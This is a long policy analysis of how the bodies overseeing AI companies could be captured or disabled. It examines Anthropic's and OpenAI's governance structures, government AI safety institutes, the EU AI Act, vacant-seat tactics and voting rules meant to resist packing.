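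The trust could also lose its majority through an empty seat, without anyone attacking it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported in early October that one of the four seats the trust fills was empty. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including founders Dario and Daniela Amodei. The charter in force before the listing gave the tie-breaking vote to the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

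### Who can overrule the trust?

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow as the trust became more powerful. *Fortune* described this in June 2026 as a kill switch that OpenAI's structure lacks. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

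The listing made the founders and employees more important. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anthropic's employees would do this through a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign in 2023 to reverse their board's decision.

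This can work as a safeguard. If the trustees became corrupt or incompetent, somebody would need the power to remove them, and employees may understand the risks of a new model better than distant shareholders do. The founders also can't abolish the trust without employee support. But founders and employees both own a lot of Anthropic stock, so they might agree to abolish it just when it was about to cost them money.

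The rules on who can sue also favour insiders. The trust's lawyers, quoted in the early critique, wrote that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. If the trustees did whatever Anthropic's executives wanted, neither the executives nor most investors would have much reason to sue. Attorneys general have no agreement with Anthropic like the one Bonta signed with OpenAI, and loops noted that the trust agreement was not public.

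### A hostile investor

No one can buy the votes that appoint OpenAI's directors without the Foundation's agreement, because the Foundation owns all the Class N shares, which carry those votes, and can refuse to create more. A buyer would have to persuade the Foundation's directors, as Musk tried to do.

Anthropic's shares trade on the stock market, but buying them wouldn't give an outsider control of the company either. Amazon, one of the largest outside owners, holds 14.6%, but its Class N shares (unrelated to OpenAI's) have no vote. They become voting Class A shares if Amazon sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Lichtenberg and Zinner report figures that imply about 17 billion Anthropic shares in total, of which at most two-thirds are Class A. By that rough estimate, someone who paid $220 billion for Amazon's entire stake would get about 9% of the general vote, and the founders would still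 have 50.1%.

Investors without votes have other leverage, as Microsoft showed in 2023. Five of the seven companies that bought Anthropic shares privately during the listing also sell it chips or computing capacity. Their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner cautions that this doesn't show that any supplier has used its contract to pressure Anthropic. Anthropic also kept about $117 billion from the share sales, against $70.7 billion in commitments due within a year, so it could resist a supplier's threat for some time. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's governance documents would prevent such a threat.

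### A proxy contest

In a proxy contest, a dissatisfied shareholder nominates candidates for the board and collects other shareholders' proxies to elect them. If OpenAI lists its shares on these terms, such candidates will have no seats to win, because shareholders don't appoint directors.

It is slightly less certain that only the Foundation can remove directors. The agreement with California gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but doesn't repeat that word for removing them. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, a summary of Delaware's conditions, describes both powers as exclusive. Even if shareholders could remove a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement, so shareholders could disrupt the board but not take it over.

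At Anthropic, the founders' share currently decides all three board seats that are in theory open to a contest, with two exceptions. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share follows the split among Class A votes. If the company that holds the share has fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days, the share disappears. In either case, whoever wins a majority of the Class A votes cast would elect the three directors.

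Buying half the Class A shares would cost roughly $500 billion at the price on 20 November. It would be cheaper to borrow shares over the record date, as Laxey did at British Land, or to persuade large funds to support a candidate. But the trust would still elect the other four directors, as long as it kept its seats filled. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

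### A shareholder suit

A stock market listing makes lawsuits easier. Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue directors for failing to balance profit, the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Shareholders of an unlisted company need 2% of the shares to bring such a suit, which would be about $17 billion worth at OpenAI's 2026 valuation. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, or about 22,500 Anthropic shares at the 20 November closing price. People harmed by the company's AI can't use this law unless they own shares.

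These suits are hard to win. A judge must accept the directors' balancing decision if they were informed and had no personal stake in it, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. OpenAI's directors have extra protection on safety questions, because they must ignore profit when deciding them and a shareholder can't fault them for doing so. Anthropic's filing describes a duty to balance all three interests, so an investor could at least argue that its board had given safety too much weight. Directors who own part of a supplier are more exposed if they vote on its contract, because the law protects only decisions made without a personal stake.

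Even a lawsuit that fails can be a nuisance, but both companies can afford the lawyers, so it is more likely to embarrass their boards than to stop them from acting.

### A slow change of members

Neither structure has much defence against gradual replacement. The Foundation's directors choose their colleagues, and the agreement with California doesn't require them to consult Bonta or give him advance notice. Three of the eleven directors joined between July and September 2026, and two of those, the banking and finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards. A majority of six like-minded directors could pick every later member, decide who sits on the safety committee and eventually give up the Class N shares, although Bonta could still challenge the loss of the shares.

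Anthropic's trust is smaller, so fewer people would be needed to change its direction. According to Zinner, its trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and appoint trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Three allies among the five trustees could replace the other two when those trustees' terms ended, then elect four of the seven directors. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees.

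Of the five original trustees, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, was still serving in October 2026. Paul Christiano, another of the five, left for a government job and is now at the OpenAI Foundation. The newer trustees are a national security specialist, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Mowshowitz thinks the current group looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. There is no evidence that anyone planned this, and people with long careers in public service may be harder to pressure than the researchers they replaced.

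Leaving seats empty would be an even simpler way to weaken the trust. With one trustee position vacant, as in October, two of the four remaining trustees could block any appointment by refusing to agree. Zinner also reports that one of the four board seats the trust fills requires an additional approval. Whoever can withhold that approval could keep the seat empty, and the trust would then have appointed only three of the six remaining directors.

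## Can government AI safety institutes be disabled without a vote?

The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart have no voting members, so a company can't pack a meeting or collect proxies to take them over. Politicians decide what the two institutes do, who runs them and how much they can spend, and can change all three quickly. AI companies also have some power, because they voluntarily hand over their models for testing.

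The US institute opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI.

### Offices without a statute

No act of Parliament or Congress created either institute. The British government announced its institute in November 2023. The US Commerce Department set up the American one that same month at President Joe Biden's direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the department. In July 2026 Congress had still not written the institute's duties into law, and nobody in the government or the AI companies was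 legally required to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Cabinet Office, since its former parent department closed in 2026 | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Head | An interim director, as of July 2026 | NIST's director, as acting head since July 2026 |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80 million to $90 million | $10 million to $15 million |
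| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The British budget in the table is an estimate from two comparisons. Transformer put US funding at about $15 million this year, including half of a two-year loan, and British funding at almost six times that. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) counted only the regular $10 million, which it put at about one-eighth of the British figure.

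### Changing the mission

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first renaming in June 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", Mitchell reported. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the institute's current mandate, which is to be the industry's main contact in government and to test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The same small office that tests US companies' models must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

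British ministers had made a milder change four months earlier, when they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in their institute's name and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. An elected government is entitled to change its advisers' priorities, so neither renaming is evidence of capture. The US institute also kept working. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

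Its leadership was less stable. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November the institute still had no permanent head.

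In June, administration officials also told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the institute publish again, in a letter reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

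ABC News went too far when it reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. NIST has since listed work on Chinese models, including one that came out in August, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. But the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained in a letter that even the assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship.

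### Giving the work to somebody else

The new order, Executive Order 14409, put security agencies in charge of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The government asks developers for up to 30 days with a powerful model before other trusted partners receive it, and classifies the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

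There is a good argument for some secrecy, because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals. It is harder to see why the testing procedure must be secret. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key ones despite an agreement with the group.

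The institute had little influence on the government's most drastic decision about an AI model. In June 2026 Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take its Fable and Mythos models offline, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The institute seems to have tested the technology only days earlier. Transformer concluded that the test results mattered much less than a struggle among people with access to the president, including several business leaders. A company that wanted a different decision therefore had more reason to contact the White House than to argue with the institute.

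Two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the administration had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials will soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more money and attention. The AP's article gives no example of an altered finding, so there is stronger evidence that the administration sidelined the institute than that any company captured it.

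### Cutting off money or models

Congress could close the US institute by removing one item from a spending bill. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion last year, and $10 million of that went to the institute, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

So far, politicians have mostly proposed giving the institute more money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents an administration request to raise its budget from $11 million to $28 million. The same request would cut NIST's overall budget by 28%, not counting projects that Congress had added. The extra money would partly serve America's "technological and marketplace dominance". An administration might request this increase if it wanted to use the institute for its own goals, but not if it wanted the institute to disappear.

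Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to put the institute into law. A statute would make the institute harder for a president to abolish, but not necessarily harder to control. A broader draft bill would let the Commerce Secretary appoint the institute's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

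AI companies can stop the testing by withholding their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. A company could also limit the testing without openly refusing it, by handing over a model two days before launch, and still tell customers that the government had tested it.

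A company that refuses might lose government contracts or public trust. After what happened to Anthropic, American developers also know that the Commerce Secretary can restrict a model. But the secretary can drop that pressure. In May the department deleted, without explanation, its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*. The deletion makes it harder for outsiders to know what the companies promised, though it doesn't end the agreements.

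Some developers want stronger government safety institutes. OpenAI, for example, has asked policymakers to give the US institute more money and support, ABC News reported. Developers may prefer predictable tests to a sudden ban.

Courts are a smaller threat to both institutes. Judges mainly review decisions that change somebody's rights or duties, and a test report doesn't require anyone to do anything. A company might sue over leaked trade secrets, but it would struggle to get an injunction against an unfavourable assessment.

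### A regulator that can issue fines

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission act without companies' permission. The Commission can demand information from the providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, and require changes or a withdrawal from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines also apply to refusing access to a model, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for a refusal that would carry no fine under the British or American system.

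A provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision made under these powers, normally within two months and ten days of learning of it. The provider can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, skipped a required procedure, misapplied the law or misused its authority. The judges can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

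Under the EU treaties, suing does not suspend the decision. The company must ask a judge separately for a suspension. It must show that its case is serious, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public's. Lost money rarely counts as irreparable harm unless it threatens the company's survival. For fines, the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee instead of payment until the case ends.

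Suspensions are possible but may not last. In September 2023 the General Court's president excused Amazon from publishing a database of its advertisements while it challenged its duties under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. The Court of Justice overturned that order six months later.

Under the cost model described earlier, a losing suit is worthwhile only if it causes enough delay. Suing in the EU courts doesn't automatically cause delay, so a company usually needs to win there. Companies do sometimes win. In 2009 the Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its market position. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice confirmed the result in 2024. Fifteen years of litigation can make officials both more careful and more timid.

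Binding powers attract lawsuits but make the Commission less dependent on goodwill. It is still exposed to politics, because commissioners may decide not to open a case and legislators can postpone duties, as they did for high-risk AI systems.

### Empty seats

A government can also stop an official body by refusing to fill its seats. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes between countries, has seven seats and needs three members to hear each case. The WTO decides by consensus, so any country in the WTO can block an appointment, and the United States began blocking all of them in 2017. Two of the last three members finished their terms on 10 December 2019, and the body has been unable to take on appeals since then.

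US officials under several presidents argued that the judges had exceeded their authority by creating obligations that countries had never accepted. They also complained that the judges missed a 90-day deadline, treated their earlier rulings as binding precedents and kept working on cases after their terms ended. Other governments accepted some of these points, but more than a hundred repeatedly asked to start filling the seats.

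A first-instance panel can still rule on a dispute, but the loser can appeal to a body with no judges, which keeps the ruling from taking effect. The United States appealed this way in January 2023, after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs. It may have sincerely objected to the Appellate Body, but it also benefited from the paralysis it had caused.

In the United States, removing a member can have the same effect. The National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and workers, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. Two seats were already vacant when Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox on 27 January 2025. Courts briefly reinstated her, but the board lacked a quorum for most of the year, until the Senate confirmed two new members in December. Its regional offices went on investigating complaints and holding union elections. However, an employer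 who lost before one of the agency's judges could delay the outcome by appealing to the board, which could not rule without a quorum.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, lost its quorum in the same week and regained it in October 2025. Trump's choice as acting head, Andrea Lucas, wanted to withdraw parts of its guidance on harassment but didn't have enough commissioners for a vote. The dismissals had therefore also stopped the president's allies from changing the policy.

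### What the Supreme Court decided

The administration defended these dismissals by arguing that laws limiting the president's power to remove commissioners were unconstitutional. The Supreme Court agreed, six to three, in Trump v. Slaughter on 29 June 2026. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. By statute, a president could remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct.

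The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to remove officials who use it. Because the Court found that the FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases or sues companies, it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from removal. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials stay accountable to the public only if they answer to an elected president, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

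Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in her dissent that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that the decision upset more than a century of practice. She also asked why the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, should be treated differently. In a separate case that day, Trump v. Cook, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

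The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but similar protections at dozens of other commissions are now unlikely to survive. The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials appointed by department heads.

### One director or several commissioners

A single director is easier to replace than a commission. The US institute lost two directors to dismissal or resignation within four months, but it kept working because NIST's director could step in as acting head. AFRINIC had no such substitute when its board fell one member short of a quorum.

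Suppose an AI commission has five seats and a quorum of three. A president who wants to control it has to find three allies and, if the law requires it, get them confirmed by the Senate. To stop the commission from acting, the president only needs to leave three seats empty. Since the Slaughter ruling, the president can probably fire commissioners immediately instead of waiting for their terms to end. The Senate could also paralyse the commission by refusing to confirm anyone.

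Dismissals don't paralyse every commission. Trump removed the FTC's Democratic commissioners and the agency stayed open with only Republicans, so he gained control of it without losing its ability to act. Bipartisan commissions used to give the minority party a say and access to information inside the agency. That protection is weaker if the president can dismiss the minority's members at will.

Giving the US institute more power could further reduce its independence. The draft bill would have it license outside auditors for large AI developers and receive reports of serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Representative Trahan's office. Under the reasoning in Slaughter, enforcing these duties against companies would count as executive power. Congress might still be able to protect a director appointed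 by the Commerce Secretary from removal without cause, but only if the courts decide that it can protect lower-ranking officials in this way. Otherwise, a company facing an unwelcome audit could ask the president to replace the director, and the president could do so without giving a reason.

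## Which membership and voting rules resist capture?

A body with voting members can write rules that make its votes harder to pack or buy. Most of these rules also hamper honest newcomers, and some protect bad leaders from their own members. The hypothetical 300-member body from the earlier cost estimates is useful for comparing the rules. Membership costs $2,500, and 60 of the 300 members vote. A company that expects to lose 35 to 25 needs 11 recruits to win, which costs $27,500 in membership fees.

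### Waiting periods

A waiting period stops new members from voting until they have belonged for some time. Suppose the 300-member body makes newcomers wait a year and charges its fee annually. The 11 recruits then cost $55,000, and the company has to know a year ahead which vote it wants to win. Its opponents also have a year to notice the newcomers. The recruits give the company a majority of one, so one more opponent would tie the vote and defeat the proposal.

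The disadvantage of restricting new members is that people often discover a standard only when it is about to affect them. In *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34*, Andy Updegrove considered a six-month wait for countries that join or upgrade their status, but worried that it would silence those with a genuine interest. A reader suggested letting a committee grow by no more than 25% a year. Updegrove replied that this would favour existing members over developing countries that were just starting to take part in standards work.

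Updegrove also suggested cancelling some votes afterwards. If a country had joined or upgraded its membership in the six months before a vote, then skipped more than half of the ballots in the three months after it, its vote would no longer count. This would have penalised the inactive newcomers in SC 34 without delaying anyone who meant to stay. But as the same reader pointed out, a standard could then be approved and lose that approval while companies were already building products to match it.

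The ICANN Business Constituency's *Comment on The Second Draft of the RIR Governance Document* (2025) called for members of regional internet registries (RIRs) to have paid their fees for a certain period before they vote. The constituency, which represents business users in ICANN's policy work, warned that the draft had no explicit safeguard against vote buying or the mass creation of shell members.

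A company can wait out any of these periods, as the IEEE's experience with paid attendees suggests. A board can also abuse the rule by calling an election just before its critics qualify to vote.

### One vote per corporate group

If the 11 recruits in the example are the company's own subsidiaries, a rule that gives each corporate group one vote prevents them from adding any votes. The company would instead have to find 11 separate businesses willing to join. The IEEE used a version of this rule in its 802.20 group.

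A limit on each group's votes or seats depends on how the body defines a group. APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, limits board seats instead of votes. Until 2023 it allowed one director per member organisation, so an owner with several member companies could in principle have won several seats. The replacement rule, which APNIC (2023) described in a notice to members, treats all organisations with the same ultimate owner as one group. No two directors may be associated with the same group, whether as directors, controlling shareholders, employees or consultants, or by receiving "material compensation" from it. The rule exempts some nonprofits.

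A definition based only on ownership would have missed the Microsoft partners who joined the Swedish working group, because they were independent businesses. APNIC's wider definition might catch some of them, depending on who paid whom. But if a body used that definition for voting, an engineer who had done one consulting job for a large company could lose their vote to that company's employees. The rule also gives a firm with 200 experts the same vote as a one-person consultancy, which may be a poor way to settle a technical question.

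### Disclosure of who pays

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write US national standards. Under its rules (ANSI, 2025), anyone with a direct interest in a standard can ask for the names of the voting committee's members and whom they represent. For members who take part as individuals, the accredited organisation must also name any sponsors, meaning organisations that provide money specifically for their participation. Outsiders can learn much less about JTC 21, the European AI standards committee.

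Disclosure may provoke opposition, but it doesn't reduce the number of votes a company can collect. If nobody reacted to news of the 11 recruits, the company would still win with them. If the news brought 11 more opponents to the meeting, the company would need 22 recruits and pay $55,000 in total.

The rule fails if people lie about their sponsors, or if the reward comes later as a contract. It can also expose honest critics who depend on the board. Giving the names to an independent election officer, who publishes only the totals for each payer, would reduce that risk.

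### Proxy limits and identity checks

The company in the example could avoid membership fees by collecting 11 proxies from the 240 members who don't vote. A limit of five proxies per person, like AFRINIC's, would barely inconvenience it, because three people could carry all 11. The limit matters more in large campaigns, because anyone with 800 proxies would need 160 people to carry them, and it would be hard to keep so many quiet. The limit also has to cover every document that lets someone vote on a member's behalf, or it fails as AFRINIC's did in June 2025.

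APNIC has members appoint proxies through the online portal where they manage their accounts. According to APNIC, only a member's main corporate contact, or someone that contact had authorised, could vote in its 2023 board election. A forger would therefore have to break into the account or deceive the contact.

Identity checks stop forged votes but not bought ones, since a member who has taken money can still log in and vote as instructed. Banning proxies altogether, as AFRINIC's receiver did for the rerun, disadvantages members who can't travel, unless the body also lets them vote online.

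### Secret ballots

In a secret ballot, a buyer can't check how people voted, which defeats schemes like Dal Bó's nine-dollar bribe. Recruits could also take a company's money and vote no. If one in five did, 15 recruits would no longer be enough to win in the 300-member body. The company would need about 20, for $50,000, and would win by 41 to 39.

Online voting can accidentally undo this protection. In its 2023 election, APNIC used a voting service that gave each voter a receipt. One receipt, APNIC's *Vote receipt* (2023), lists the four candidates the voter chose and includes a request to print or save the page. Members can use the receipt to check that the system recorded their choices correctly, but also to prove to a buyer how they voted. A receipt that confirmed only that a vote had arrived would be safer.

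Secret ballots suit elections better than decisions by delegates. A country's representative on a standards committee is supposed to follow the national position, but if the committee voted in secret, nobody at home could tell whether they did.

### Balance rules

ANSI tells standards developers to sort committee members into interest categories and to consider at least three: producers, users and general interest. By its traditional criteria, no category should make up more than one-third of a committee that deals with safety standards, or a majority of any other committee. In a committee of 30, producers could fill up to 10 seats if the subject is safety and up to 15 otherwise.

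The lower limit also makes it harder for producers to block a standard. ANSI suggests requiring approval by two-thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions. On a committee of 30, ten producers can't block a proposal if everyone else votes for it, because 20 votes are exactly two-thirds. But if one supporter is absent, the proposal gets 19 of 29 votes and fails. Under the weaker limit, the committee could have 15 producers, enough to block any proposal. An AI company would therefore benefit if a committee treated a standard as a matter of quality management rather than safety.

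Suppose the 300-member body lets no category account for more than a third of the votes cast, and that all 25 supporters and none of the 35 opponents are producers. The producers would count for 17.5 votes against 35, however many more of them joined. To gain more votes, the company would have to enrol its recruits as users or members of the public.

ANSI forbids membership categories created to get around its balance requirement, and it normally counts consultants with whoever they represent. But a business that depends on one AI company's models counts as a user and may vote like a producer. The remedy for imbalance is also mild. A committee must try to recruit the missing interests, but it may stay unbalanced if too few consumer groups can afford to take part. ANSI also prohibits any interest from dominating the process, but it requires a test for dominance only if an interested party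 complains in writing.

### Supermajorities

A supermajority rule makes it more expensive to get a proposal approved. If the 300-member body required two-thirds of the votes cast, the company would need twice as many yes votes as no votes. It would need 70 votes to beat 35 opponents, so it would have to add 45 recruits to its 25 supporters, at a cost of $112,500.

The same rule makes it cheaper to block a proposal. Suppose the company wants to stop a new safety requirement that 45 of the 60 voters favour and 15 oppose.

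| Approval rule | No votes that defeat 45 yes votes | Recruits needed | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 45 | 30 | $75,000 |
| Two-thirds | 23 | 8 | $20,000 |
| Three-quarters | 16 | 1 | $2,500 |

Whether a supermajority requirement protects an oversight body depends on what happens when a vote fails. A failed vote to weaken an existing safety rule leaves the rule in place, but a failed vote to adopt the first rule on a new danger leaves the danger unregulated, which may be all an opponent wants. The IEEE's ultra-wideband group, for example, deadlocked and failed to adopt a standard.

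Requiring a supermajority of all members, rather than of those who vote, can make rules almost impossible to change. APNIC's by-laws used to require agreement from two-thirds of its entire membership, which APNIC (2023) called "practically impossible". It had about 9,700 members that year, so a change needed about 6,467 votes. Only a quarter of members voted on new by-laws in September, according to Vegoda's *Network Infrastructure Must be Stable*. Even a unanimous vote at that turnout would have fallen about 4,000 short.

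By then the threshold was lower. APNIC is legally a committee of an Australian company, whose directors can change the by-laws without asking members. Until 2023 the company had a single director, APNIC's chief executive. APNIC's board members began joining as company directors that year, and in July the directors used this power to reduce the requirement to two-thirds of votes cast.

The change gave power to the members, but an attacker could also use the board's ability to change by-laws without a member vote. APNIC's board decided that such changes should in future require approval from at least 75% of the directors. A group that won that many seats could still rewrite the election rules by itself.

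### Selection by lot

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no formal members to elect its leaders. A nominating committee chooses one candidate for each open post, and another body must confirm the choice. The IETF draws the committee's ten voting members at random from a pool of volunteers. No more than two of them may share the same main affiliation, such as an employer.

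Most volunteers qualify by attending three of the previous five meetings, in person or online. Before the draw, the chair publishes the list of volunteers and says which future lottery results will supply the random numbers, so anyone can later repeat the calculation that selects the members. A company that fills the pool with its own people still can't choose which of them serve.

Without the limit of two, the odds would depend on the company's share of the pool. If that share is *p* and the pool is large, the chance of getting exactly *k* of the ten seats is

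C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from ten. Adding the results for six to ten seats gives the chance of a majority. The committee also needs seven voting members present to choose a candidate, so four who stayed away could prevent a decision.

| Share of the pool | Chance of six or more seats | Chance of four or more seats |
|---|---|---|
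| 20% | 0.6% | 12% |
| 30% | 4.7% | 35% |
| 40% | 17% | 62% |
| 50% | 38% | 83% |
| 60% | 63% | 95% |

A company with 30% of the pool would be unlikely to win a majority in any one year. But the IETF draws a new committee every year, and over ten years the chance of at least one majority would be about 38%. Each year, the company would also have about a one-in-three chance of being able to stall the committee, although the other members can vote to recall someone who disrupts the work.

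If everyone declares their affiliation honestly, the limit removes both dangers, because two people cannot win a vote or break the quorum. *Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) describes three ways round it: a company can ally with at least two other organisations, reward people who work elsewhere, or have its volunteers give false affiliations.

An open alliance would need many volunteers. Against 300 independent volunteers, a single company with no limit on its seats would need 365 of its own for a better than even chance of a majority. Duke calculates that three allied organisations, each limited to two seats, would need 771 between them. Hiding affiliations is easier because the IETF doesn't routinely check them, although it publishes them so that others can object.

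In July 2026 the limit changed who was selected. IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) shows that four of the first ten people drawn from a pool of 168 worked for Huawei companies. The chair kept two and replaced the other two from further down the list. A company with many engineers at IETF meetings will naturally have many volunteers, so this is no sign of an attack. But without the limit, Huawei employees would have held enough seats to prevent a quorum.

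The chair also had to recognise that companies with different names were related. In the IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025), 30 of the 192 people listed a Huawei company, under many spellings. Three more listed Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm. The limit refers only to volunteers with "the same primary affiliation", so someone has to decide whether a subsidiary with another name counts as the same affiliation.

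Online attendance has made it cheaper to pack the volunteer pool. A volunteer once had to make three trips over at least eight months, but can now log in three times, possibly for free. Duke warns that one person could even register under several names. A sudden rise in volunteers should alert the IETF, but honest growth can look the same. The pool grew from 116 to 266 in a single year, and Salz could not explain why in *Second Report on the RFC 8989 Experiment* (2023). Salz also found that 1,438 people had been eligible, and persuading more of them to volunteer would make the pool harder to pack without excluding anyone.

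Suppose the 300-member body drew a committee of ten at random from its 60 regular voters and let a majority of the committee decide, with no limit per company. The 25 supporters would have a 17% chance of getting six or more seats. Adding the 11 recruits to the pool would raise that to 39%, at the same $27,500 cost that would guarantee a win in an open vote. A limit of two per company would lower those odds further. But a random draw would also remove an election in which honest members could campaign against their leaders.

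### APNIC's 2023 election

Lu Heng, whose company Cloud Innovation was fighting AFRINIC in court, stood for APNIC's board in early 2023. Four of the board's seven elected seats, a majority, were open. Candidates associated with Larus, Lu's address-leasing business, proposed lower fees, a move from Brisbane to Singapore and a structure in which "businesses are free to run unhindered", according to Information Age's *Reports of threats over IP address control*. Lu told the magazine that he wanted better governance and had no personal interest in the outcome. An opposing candidate, Rob Thomas, feared that the group wanted to remove controls on addresses and push up their price.

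Some members received calls from people pretending to represent APNIC, and others received anonymous threats. One member said a caller told them to keep quiet about APNIC. The published reports don't establish who made the calls.

APNIC had recently adopted a code of conduct for candidates and hired the law firm Maddocks to rule on complaints. Maddocks found nine breaches from nearly 40 complaints, but APNIC (2023) published only one before the election. It withheld the other eight because candidates threatened to seek injunctions, which could have interrupted the vote. The published breach concerned Larissa Santos, a Larus nominee, who had sent unsolicited campaign emails using data that probably came from APNIC's records. Members therefore voted without most of the information the code was supposed to give them.

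None of the four linked candidates that Vegoda counted won a seat. The network engineer Karl Kloppenborg had urged Australian and New Zealand members to act, warning that Larus or the Number Resource Society backed at least five candidates (Kloppenborg 2023, *An urgent call to action*). It is hard to know how much this appeal mattered, but the members defeated the group before APNIC adopted its by-laws against such campaigns.

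After the election, JPNIC, which manages internet addresses in Japan, published *An Appeal for Reinforcement of the Governing Mechanism of APNIC* (2023), calling for stronger by-laws. That September, APNIC's members approved five changes (APNIC, 2023). One was the limit of one seat per corporate group. Candidates must also now live in the region and have attended at least three of the previous seven conferences. Only one resident of a given country or territory can win a seat each year. People who are suing APNIC, or who work for a company that is, can't stand for election.

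These changes restrict only who can run, so a company could still enroll new members to vote for an eligible candidate. Some could also protect a bad board. If AFRINIC had adopted the ban on litigants, it would have kept Lu off the board but also disqualified a member who went to court to demand an overdue election.

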